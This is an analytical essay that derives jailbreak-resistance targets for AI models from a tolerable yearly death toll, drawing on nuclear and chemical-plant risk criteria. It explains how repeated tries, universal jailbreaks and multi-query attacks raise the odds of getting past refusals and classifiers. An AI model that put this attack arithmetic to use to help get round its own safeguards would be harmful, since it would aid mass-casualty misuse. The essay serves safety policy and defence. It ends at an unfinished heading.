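# Setting jailbreak-resistance targets from a tolerable death toll and the number of attackers

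## What the calculation is and what goes into it

Developers of large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, worry that a capable model could help someone kill a great many people, most plausibly with a biological or chemical weapon. They therefore use safeguards to stop users from getting such help. These include training the model to refuse, banning accounts, and using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of getting around safeguards to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for nearly every request.

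AI safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and its February 2026 risk report acknowledged that hackers and hired testers had found ways through. A developer therefore has to decide how high a chance of failure it can accept. One proposal is to calculate this, following nuclear and chemical safety, where regulators set a limit on risk before anyone estimates the risk. The developer first chooses the tolerable toll, T, which is the largest number of expected deaths per year from misuse of the model that it will tolerate. It then estimates the number of attackers, meaning people or very small groups that make a serious attempt at mass killing in a given year. From these it works out the largest chance each attacker can have of getting past the safeguards if expected deaths are to stay within T.

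### Why a blocking rate does not settle it

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, adopted a numerical rule for releasing a model. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", which means the model must refuse more than 95% of the forbidden biology and chemistry questions in an internal test set. AI Lab Watch complained in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not specified whether the rule applies with or without jailbreaks. That matters a great deal, but specifying it would still not show whether 95% is good enough.

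Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of attackers, which is a more generous assumption than stopping 95% of questions. A model that would add 20,000 deaths in an average year without safeguards would still add 1,000 with them, while a much weaker model that would have added two deaths a year would add one every ten years. The same percentage reduction can therefore leave very different death tolls. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, insist on stating added risk in absolute terms for a similar reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

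"Expected" deaths are an average over everything that might happen. A yearly chance of 1 in 500 that 10,000 people die counts as 20 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. The average puts different risks in a common unit, but it doesn't distinguish rare disasters from steady losses, whereas F-N curves do so by plotting how often events kill N or more people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* shows a related way to judge safeguards, by how much risk they remove. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change with better models and with various protective measures.

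### Building the formula

Without an AI model, N attackers a year each have a chance p₀ of succeeding, and a success kills D people on average, so expected deaths per year are N × p₀ × D. An AI model with no safeguards raises each attacker's chance to p₁. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the uplift.

Now add safeguards. Write b for the bypass probability, the chance that one attacker, over a whole attempt, gets help equal to that of the model without safeguards. Anyone who fails to get through falls back to p₀. Expected deaths are then

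N × [b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀] × D

which rearranges to N × p₀ × D plus N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D. The deaths in N × p₀ × D happen whether or not the model exists. What the model adds is

**extra expected deaths per year = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D**

Set this equal to T and solve for b:

**b = T / (N × (p₁ − p₀) × D)**

The target is the number of deaths tolerated divided by the number the model would add if it had no safeguards.

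The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 attackers try, a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, each success kills 10,000 people, and the tolerable toll is 20 added deaths a year. Without safeguards, the model adds 100 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20,000 deaths a year. The allowed b, the fraction of attackers who get past the safeguards, is therefore 20 / 20,000, or 1 in 1,000. Safeguards that stop all but 1 attacker in 20 let through 50 times too many.

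With 1,000 attackers instead of 100, the toll without safeguards is 200,000 and the allowed b drops tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. The uplift and the deaths per success affect b in the same way, so a tenfold error in any of these inputs makes b wrong by a factor of ten. If b comes out above 1, which is impossible for a probability, the model is already under the limit without safeguards. This would happen if the model raised the chance of success by only a thousandth of a percentage point, which would add 10 deaths a year without safeguards and give a b of 2.

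Real inputs are much less certain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combined estimates of how many people have the skills, how many of them would try in a year, how often an attack would succeed and how many people would die. For a future model that coached people through both laboratory work and planning, with no further safeguards, this gave 14,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers, compared with 2,000 without such a model. A bypass probability of 5% would leave about 600 of the 12,000 extra deaths, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 would leave 12. But Righetti's estimate of 14,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% probability that the true value lies between 1,200 and 305,000.

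### Per prompt, per attempt, per attacker

Most published figures on jailbreak resistance are not values of b. They are attack success rates, the share of test prompts or test attacks that get through, and it is easy to read one as the other. Three different chances are in play:

- Success per prompt is the chance that the model answers one forbidden message, sent once.
- Success per attempt is the chance that someone working on an attack gets, over the whole project, help as good as an unsafeguarded model would give. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count a project as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.
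- Success per attacker is the chance that a given person manages this at least once in the year, over all the projects that person starts.

If each attacker makes one attempt a year, b is the success rate both per attempt and per attacker. If attackers try more than once a year, N has to count attempts instead of people.

xAI's 1 in 20 is a figure per prompt. The robustness test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is also of this kind: it uses single-turn jailbreak templates, so each test is one message and one reply. An attacker has no reason to stop after one message. If each try has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 5% per try it is 64% after only 20 tries and over 99% after 100. To keep the chance of a single forbidden answer below 1 in 1,000 over 100 tries, the rate per prompt would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

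An attacker usually needs more than one answer, which lowers the bypass probability. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If an attacker needs 30 separate answers and each prompt has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of collecting all 30 is practically zero with one try per question and about 84% with 100 tries per question. The bypass probability at a 95% block rate therefore depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets before losing the account. A universal jailbreak raises it further, because the attacker needs only one bypass instead of 30. This is why Anthropic, in its May 2025 account of its safeguards, named publicly available universal jailbreaks that give persistent guidance as the most important threat.

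The 63% also assumes that every request is equally easy to get through, but some are harder than others. Suppose half of the forbidden questions have a 2% chance per try and half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has an answer to 43% of them, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of questions still unanswered after N tries (N here counts tries, not attackers) then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), with α often below 1, which is far slower than the simple formula predicts. The ranking of attacks can therefore depend on the number of tries. In their tests on a small OpenAI model, an attack that did worse than another on a single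 try had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testers can also use the method to predict success rates for more tries than they ran. From 100 tries per question, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline method.

Even the count of successful jailbreaks depends on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent identical requests repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when another AI model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

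### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is short because it leaves things out. Four assumptions carry most of the weight:

- The number of attackers is fixed. N is the same with or without the model, and however good the safeguards are. Righetti's own estimates already depart from this: among people with a science or engineering degree, the rate of trying doubles once models give substantial help.
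- Attempts are independent, so that one attacker getting through makes it no likelier that the next one will. A universal jailbreak posted online breaks this at a stroke. The average, N × b, survives if b is the true average over good years and bad, but testers who each work alone will not measure that average.
- Bypass is all or nothing. In reality an attacker may get part of the help. Anthropic reports, on limited testing, that most of the jailbreaks it has found also make the model's answers worse.
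- Skill has nothing to do with bypass. Suppose half of the attackers have a bypass probability of 2 in 1,000 and gain 4 percentage points from the model, while the other half never get through and would gain nothing. The averages are those of the toy case, 1 in 1,000 and 2 points, yet expected deaths are twice as high.

Clymer and colleagues published a more elaborate model, which counts the extra hours an attacker needs to get past safeguards instead of assuming that safeguards stop attackers completely. It also relies on a fixed number of attempts and on independence. They list six assumptions, concede that some are false, and argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. They call it a toy model but prefer it to having no model.

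### Where the idea came from, and who has published a number

For advanced AI, the proposal to derive safety measures from a limit on risk goes back to a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. AI companies had been setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra precautions start, without saying what risk those levels correspond to. Koessler and colleagues proposed first stating how much risk is acceptable, then mapping the routes by which a model could lead to harm, and then finding the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit and the safety measures that would bring it back under. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way. Solving for b is a special case in which the model already exists, so its abilities are fixed and only the safeguards can be adjusted.

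Koessler and colleagues recommended that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates for AI draw on very little incident data and a lot of expert judgement. They also saw that a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues connected the results of safeguard testing to a threshold T, but they did not give T a value.

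As of December 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have published a maximum bypass probability per attacker. xAI came closest in form, with a numerical limit that decided whether a model could be released, but the limit applied per prompt. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still included this 1-in-20 rule in December 2025. The June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), states the criteria for accepting risk in words, such as "appropriate safety margins". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' policies, had already given xAI 0% for expressing its risk tolerance as severity times probability, because xAI had named a severity (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but described the probability only as "non-trivial".

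Anthropic also rates its risks in words. In February 2026 it put the contribution of its models to catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, two categories of risk had risen by then, neither above "low", and Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had earlier missed. The company does give one relevant number. It had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, and by February it knew of none in the previous six months or more. However, a share of days is hard to convert into b, because for someone who needs help over three months, it matters greatly whether those days are scattered or consecutive.

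The law is no more specific. California's statute on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statute penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing any shared standard.

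Anterola and colleagues have published the closest thing to the full backward calculation, for cyberattacks and in dollars. They multiply attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the harm expected without AI, and calculate how far access to the model would have to shrink to keep the extra harm under a limit. For a limit of $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access brings, and for $500 million, to about 0.74%. These figures imply about $67 billion of extra harm a year at full public access. Anterola and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative targets for auditors, based on their own guesses for many of the inputs. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

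## How nuclear and chemical safety set limits on mass deaths

Nuclear engineers began proposing numerical limits on accidents in the 1960s, and regulators of chemical plants later adopted their own. Both had to plan for disasters that had never happened at their plants. An average yearly death toll does not distinguish such disasters from steady losses, so many regulators use a graph to set a limit on how often accidents of each size may happen.

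### Drawing and reading an F-N curve

Four serious accidents are possible at a hypothetical chemical plant. Analysts have estimated how often each would happen and how many people it would kill.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 3 | 1 in 500 years | 0.006 |
| Fire | 10 | 1 in 2,000 years | 0.005 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.006 |
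| Toxic cloud | 300 | 1 in 20,000 years | 0.015 |

On an F-N curve, N is a number of deaths, not attackers, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The easiest way to draw the curve is to start with the worst accident and add the others one by one. Only the toxic cloud can kill more than 60 people, so F is 0.00005 for N from 61 to 300. Adding the explosion raises F to 0.00015 for N from 11 to 60. The fire raises it to 0.00065 for N from 4 to 10, and the leak to 0.00265 for N from 1 to 3. The curve therefore falls in steps as N increases. The sum of F over every N from 1 to 300 is 0.032, the same expected deaths per year as the total of the last column, and the curve also shows how those deaths are spread over small and large accidents.

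A criterion line is a limit on the same graph, and a plant meets it only if no part of the staircase rises above it. Suppose the limit is F = 0.01/N. The plant is below the limit at 3 deaths (0.00265 against 0.0033), at 10 (0.00065 against 0.001) and, narrowly, at 60 (0.00015 against 0.00017). At 300 deaths its figure is 0.00005 against a limit of 0.000033, so the plant fails, entirely because of the toxic cloud.

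### What the slope means

TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* explains that a criterion line limits the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths to F = C/N^α. The base point C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α determines how steeply the limit falls as N increases. Engineers plot the line on logarithmic axes, where it is straight and has a slope of −α.

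With slope −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that, for a single accident, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on the line. If C is 0.001, the line allows a one-death accident every thousand years or a thousand-death accident every million years, and either adds 0.001 expected deaths a year. The line therefore gives a thousand deaths in one accident the same weight as one death in each of a thousand accidents.

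With slope −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. *Flood risk evaluation*, a draft textbook chapter, calls slope −1 risk neutral and slope −2 risk averse, and traces the steeper slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. With C again at 0.001, an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen at most once in a billion years. It then adds 0.000001 expected deaths a year, a thousandth of what the line allows for an accident that kills one person.

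A slope of −1 is "neutral" only for accidents taken one at a time. If a plant's curve follows a slope −1 line all the way down, each further factor of ten in accident size adds to the total expected deaths. With F = 0.01/N, a curve that stops at 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 expected deaths a year, and one that stops at a million gives 0.14. The total has no upper limit unless something caps the size of the accident. With slope −2 and C = 0.001, it can never exceed about 0.0016. The number of people living near a chemical plant roughly limits how many an accident there can kill, but an epidemic has no such limit.

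### The limits that regulators chose

The first well-known limit line dates from 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority presented one at a symposium on where to build reactors. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) reviews it along with its early alternatives. Farmer measured the severity of an accident by how much radioactive iodine-131 would escape, not by deaths, and limited the frequency of each accident separately. The slope was −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer. Farmer also proposed a ceiling of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year, which is a tolerable toll in the sense used here. Later British papers changed the slope to −1. Because the line limited iodine releases, analysts still had to work out separately how much harm a release would do at a particular site.

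Another British proposal, by G. H. Kinchin in 1978 and 1979, started from a total risk for the whole country. Kinchin suggested that the risk of early death from all reactors together should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, assumed there would be 100 reactors, and gave each a hundredth of the total. Any limit for one installation implies something about how many installations there will be, and Kinchin stated that assumption explicitly.

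*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives Britain's present figure as a single point. An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The invented plant passes, since its frequency for 50 or more deaths is 0.00015 per year, or about 1 in 6,700. It fails only if someone extends the point into a line with slope −1, which gives the F = 0.01/N used above.

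The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Analysts studied the danger to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports and, after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

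The Dutch limit for an industrial installation is F = 0.001/N². Hong Kong, where tall housing blocks stand close to chemical stores, uses F = 0.001/N and adds a cut-off to avoid major disasters. At 1,000 deaths the limit drops to 1 in a billion per year, so in practice no installation may be capable of a larger accident, however unlikely. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* gives these limits. Officials can still approve a project that breaches the guidelines, but only at a senior level of the administration.

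| Deaths in one accident | UK point, extended at slope −1 | Hong Kong | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million, then the cut-off | 1 in a billion |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the extended British limit is 10,000 times as permissive as the Dutch one, even though both countries are rich and cautious and have large chemical industries. The safety literature therefore offers no single figure for society's tolerance of mass death, and its figures differ by as much as the estimates of the number of attackers.

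Bowen, whose 1975 proposal Griesmeyer and Okrent describe, opposed setting progressively lower limits for larger accidents, because operators would find it difficult to show that a plant met them, or even to meet them at all. Bowen preferred to keep one moderate limit and require very high confidence, say 99%, that the plant met it. After a catastrophe, nobody can easily tell whether the public was unlucky or the analysis had badly underestimated the risk. Requiring more confidence in the analysis, unlike lowering the limit, guards against such an underestimate.

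### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different route, which NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces from the 1950s onwards. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the commission's independent advisory committee to call for numerical goals, and the commission adopted them in 1986. The 1986 policy statement was still unchanged in August 2025. It has two numerical objectives:

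- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Guidance for newer reactor designs translates these into 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

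Neither the prompt-death goal nor the cancer goal limits mass deaths. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal limits individual risk, since it does not depend on how many people are exposed. The same is true of the prompt-death goal. If 100 people live within a mile of one plant and 10,000 within a mile of another, and each person's risk is exactly at the limit, both plants meet the goal, even though the first causes 0.00005 expected prompt deaths a year in that zone and the second causes 0.005.

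The commission compares its goals with the mean of the estimated risk, which can be well above the middle value when the estimate is very uncertain. Suppose analysts think that a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. The middle value is 1 in a million, but the mean is 3.7 in a million, nearly all of it from the worst case. The policy also calls for a full account of the uncertainties, though the advisory committee complained in 1986 that it saw no proper guidance on what to do with them. In 1990 the commission decided that the uncertainties were still too large to use numerical risk objectives as licensing requirements. Its staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, not to approve or reject a particular plant.

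The 1983 version of the policy left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The commission promised to do everything necessary to keep these risks very low but did not give a number.

### Between the limit and the trivial

A plant that meets a limit may still have to reduce its risk further. HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, except for special reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and regulators usually ask for nothing more unless a reasonable improvement is available. The upper boundary of the bottom region is a yearly risk of death of about 1 in a million for any one person. TU Delft calculates that lifelong exposure to that risk shortens life expectancy by about a day. The top region begins at a yearly risk of death of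 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

In the region between, people tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, and the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still compulsory.

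The invented plant passes the British test at 50 deaths, so suppose it lies in this middle region. Its toxic cloud accounts for 0.015 expected deaths a year, or 0.3 over twenty years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes removing the cloud worth about £300,000. The operator clearly has to buy a device that removes it for £200,000, and very likely one that costs £600,000, but could refuse one that costs £30 million. The line between "more" and "grossly more" is a matter of judgement, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major-accident sites, says this judgement should take account of large numbers of people dying at once.

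HSE enforces the limits less strictly than the diagrams suggest. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's policy is not to force operators to reduce a risk when the only objection is the number of people who could die together. Operators should take cheap measures voluntarily, and larger improvements can wait until equipment reaches the end of its life. In the 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the 1-in-5,000 criterion. In June 2025, it announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

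### From a limit on deaths to a target for one device

Chemical companies use layers of protection analysis to turn these limits into reliability requirements for individual safeguards, such as valves. They start with an event that could set off an accident, list the independent safeguards that could prevent it from causing deaths, and estimate the chance that each fails when needed. Multiplying the event's frequency by these probabilities gives the frequency of the accident. If that is too high, the size of the gap determines how reliable an additional safeguard must be.

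Suppose that the toxic cloud at the invented plant begins with a failure of the cooling system, which happens once in ten years. Operators miss the alarm 1 time in 10. The emergency relief system fails 1 time in 100. The wind blows towards the houses half the time. The frequency of the disaster is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per year

which is the 1 in 20,000 of the table. The company now considers an automatic shutdown system. If the system fails to work with probability q when the cooling stops, the frequency falls to 0.00005 × q, and so the largest acceptable q is

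**q = limit for 300 deaths / 0.00005**

Everything now depends on whose limit it is. The extended British line allows 0.000033, so q can be as high as two in three, and almost any device will do. Hong Kong's line allows a tenth of that, and the system may fail 1 time in 15. Under the Dutch line it may fail only about 1 time in 4,500. (The plant's other accidents would also break the Hong Kong and Dutch lines and would need measures of their own.)

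Engineers state the result as a safety integrity level (SIL), defined in the international standard IEC 61508. For devices that have to act less than about once a year, SIL 1 means a chance of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, where the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The shutdown system has to meet SIL 1 under Hong Kong's line and SIL 3 under the Dutch line. Each level sets requirements for design, installation and regular testing, which become far more expensive to meet towards the top of the scale.

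Jailbreak-resistance targets can be calculated with this same division, using the safeguard in place of the shutdown system and the bypass probability in place of q.

The calculation so far allots the entire limit to the toxic cloud. In 1985 the American advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical objective. Limiting the cloud to 10% tightens the target under Hong Kong's line from 1 in 15 to 1 in 150, so the device would have to meet SIL 2.

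Multiplying the chances is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000. If both also depend on a sensor that fails 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about 1 time in 900. A proposal submitted to Canada's nuclear regulator in 1978 dealt with this partly by barring analysts from claiming a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 for any safety system, however reliable it looked on paper. Griesmeyer and Okrent explain that such restrictions were meant to compensate for uncertainty and to make designers work on both preventing accidents and containing them. They also complained that the proposal did not say how to handle human error or other causes that could disable several systems at once, and that sabotage fitted poorly into a scheme built around failing components.

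American reactors have a well-documented target for a single barrier. In its 1980 trial proposal, the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a reactor core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. It therefore wanted a separate limit for the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping the reactor. The resulting targets were a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year and a chance below 1 in 10 that the containment fails once the core is damaged. Together they allow one release in 100,000 years. The staff later estimated that a plant needed to limit large early releases to about 1 in 100,000 per year to meet the goal for prompt deaths.

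The commission took a long time to make the levels fit together. In its 1986 policy, it had suggested a stricter guideline for large releases, 1 in a million per year, without defining "large". According to NRC records, the staff spent years looking for a definition and concluded in 1993 that any they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. The commission let them stop. The advisory committee had warned that a technical target derived from a policy must not become so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. Cautious rounding at every step can make a target that strict even if nobody has decided to tolerate fewer deaths.

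### The case against criterion lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. These problems arise because whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line.

It is easy to construct an unreasonable case, in which a plant fails the limit despite causing fewer expected deaths than one that passes. Under the line F = 0.01/N, the limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people, with a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 per year, therefore fails, although it causes only 0.012 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve runs exactly along the line from 1 death to 1,000 passes, with 0.075 expected deaths a year, about six times as many.

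Comparing designs against the limit can give inconsistent results. Suppose a company has two designs. The first could have an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 9 in 10,000 per year, or 90% of the limit. The second is the plant that just failed, at 120% of the limit at 100 deaths. The first design ranks better. But the site also has a storage tank, identical under both designs, which could kill 10 people with a frequency of 5 in 10,000 per year. With the tank included, the first design reaches 14 in 10,000 at 10 deaths, or 140% of the limit. The second is well below the limit at 10 deaths and still at 120% at 100 deaths, so it now ranks better, even though the tank gives no reason to prefer either design. The first design still has fewer expected deaths, 0.014 a year against 0.017.

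Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst gives every accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. The tank then adds the same amount to both designs' totals, so it can never change their order. The score can be the number of deaths, or it can give extra weight to large accidents. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, which makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count about as much as 4,000 separate deaths. Because the score can include aversion to large disasters, that aversion is no reason to prefer a line.

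Defenders of criterion lines can reply that nobody applies them mechanically. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and concedes that F-N curves have drawbacks, but finds them "a helpful tool if used sensibly". This is a fair answer to the complaint about plants that narrowly fail, since officials can use discretion. But it doesn't adequately address the storage tank example, where the criterion puts two designs in the wrong order and so is misleading even as a guideline.

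A better reply is that minimising harm sets no upper limit on it, so the least harmful of three terrible designs may still be terrible. HSE likewise objects to cost-benefit rules in general because they impose no upper limit, while society regards some risks as too great whatever the benefits. Capping total expected harm sets a limit and keeps the consistency. The tolerable toll T is such a cap, with harm measured in deaths.

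Someone then has to choose the harm score, and governments have not settled on one. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, notes that the Netherlands uses lines that give extra weight to large accidents for its chemical industry, but counts deaths one for one in cost-benefit studies of its flood defences. Using a line does not avoid this difficulty, since someone has to choose its slope, and the Dutch disagreement is about that same choice.

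A cap of 0.032 expected deaths a year would allow the invented plant, but it would also allow an installation with a 1 in 31 million yearly chance of killing a million people. A regulator who cares about the difference can raise the harm score for large accidents, or can set the cap and still ask for the F-N curve, without making approval depend on whether the curve stays below a limit line.

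## Choosing a tolerable death toll for an AI model

A limit of 20 expected deaths a year is incomplete unless it specifies which models and which deaths it covers. It could apply to one model or to every model on the market. It could count everyone killed in attacks by people who used AI, or only the deaths that would not have happened without AI. These choices can change the safeguard target as much as the number itself.

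### One model, one company or all of them

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, although discussion of AI risk usually concerns one company at a time. Suppose that society tolerates 100 expected deaths a year from AI misuse and that ten comparable models are on the market. An equal split allows each model 10 expected deaths a year.

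Whether each model's safeguards must then be ten times better depends on how many of the models each attacker tries. In the invented example used earlier, 100 attackers a year would cause 20,000 extra deaths with the help of an unsafeguarded model. If each attacker uses only one of the ten models, and they spread out evenly, each model faces 10 attackers and would add 2,000 deaths without safeguards. The allowed bypass probability is 10 / 2,000, or 1 in 200, the same as for a single model with the whole allowance. But an attacker who fails with one model can try the next. If everyone tries all ten, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting past at least one is almost ten times the chance for each, so every model has to meet 1 in 2,000.

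Equal shares also work only if every developer keeps to them. If nine models meet the target of 1 in 2,000 and the tenth lets through 1 attacker in 20, the toll is nearly 1,100 deaths a year. The tenth model alone accounts for 1,000 of those deaths, so the other nine developers could not bring the toll below that even with perfect safeguards.

Under a limit per model, a company that sells five versions of a model gets five allowances. A limit per company prevents this, but gives a small firm the same allowance as one with a hundred times as many users. A limit per use would be worse, because the total risk would grow with the number of uses. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years.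 A limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a chatbot with a billion conversations a day to cause one every day, on average.

Developers also have to divide the limit among hazards. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer that uses its whole limit on biological weapons has nothing left for chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a strict 12-month window would miss the resulting deaths. Developers can avoid this by counting each death in the year the model gave the help.

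### Which deaths count as added

In the invented example, attackers would kill 10,000 people in an average year even if no AI model existed. No developer could hold the total to 20, so T has to limit the deaths the model adds. Estimating those requires a baseline, which is the number of deaths expected without the model. Attackers would still have the internet, other companies' chatbots and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

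*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, reports that developers use several baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. The choice of baseline can change how much risk a new model is judged to add. Suppose an open-weight model already raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2.5%, and a new model would raise it to 3%. The new model adds 2 percentage points compared with a world without either model, but only 0.5 points compared with a world that already has the open-weight model.

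- Compared with a world without AI, the new model adds 2 percentage points and 20,000 deaths. A limit of 20 allows a bypass probability of 1 in 1,000.
- Compared with a world that has the open-weight model, it adds half a point and 5,000 deaths, and the allowed bypass probability rises to 1 in 250.
- If the open-weight model improves until it also gives 3%, the new model adds nothing and needs no safeguards at all.

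The right way to estimate how many lives a safeguard would save is to account for the help attackers can already get elsewhere. If they can download the same help, refusing to give it saves few people and still inconveniences biologists with legitimate questions. But this method fails as a basis for a limit as soon as two companies use it. Suppose both release unsafeguarded models, either of which would raise attackers' chance of success to 3%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing because the other is available, so neither counts the 20,000 deaths a year that result. Koessler and colleagues foresaw a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

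A baseline that moves with the market causes problems more slowly, because each release is compared with the world the last one left. If ten releases in a row each add 20 expected deaths, the total reaches 200 even though every release met a limit of 20. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators use a moving comparison, requiring that a new system be at least as safe as the existing ones. That works for trains because existing trains are already very safe, which nobody has shown of the AI models now on sale.

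OpenAI has left room for a competitor baseline. Its framework says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. California chose a fixed baseline. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer does not have to count information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This exemption covers an answer found in a textbook but not one that only a rival's chatbot would give.

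A fixed baseline like this works better for a limit. In the calculations that follow, T covers the deaths a model adds to a world in which attackers have the internet but no AI. The drawback is that a developer may have to build expensive safeguards that save few lives while an open-weight model offers the same help.

### Deaths, disasters or a balance with benefits

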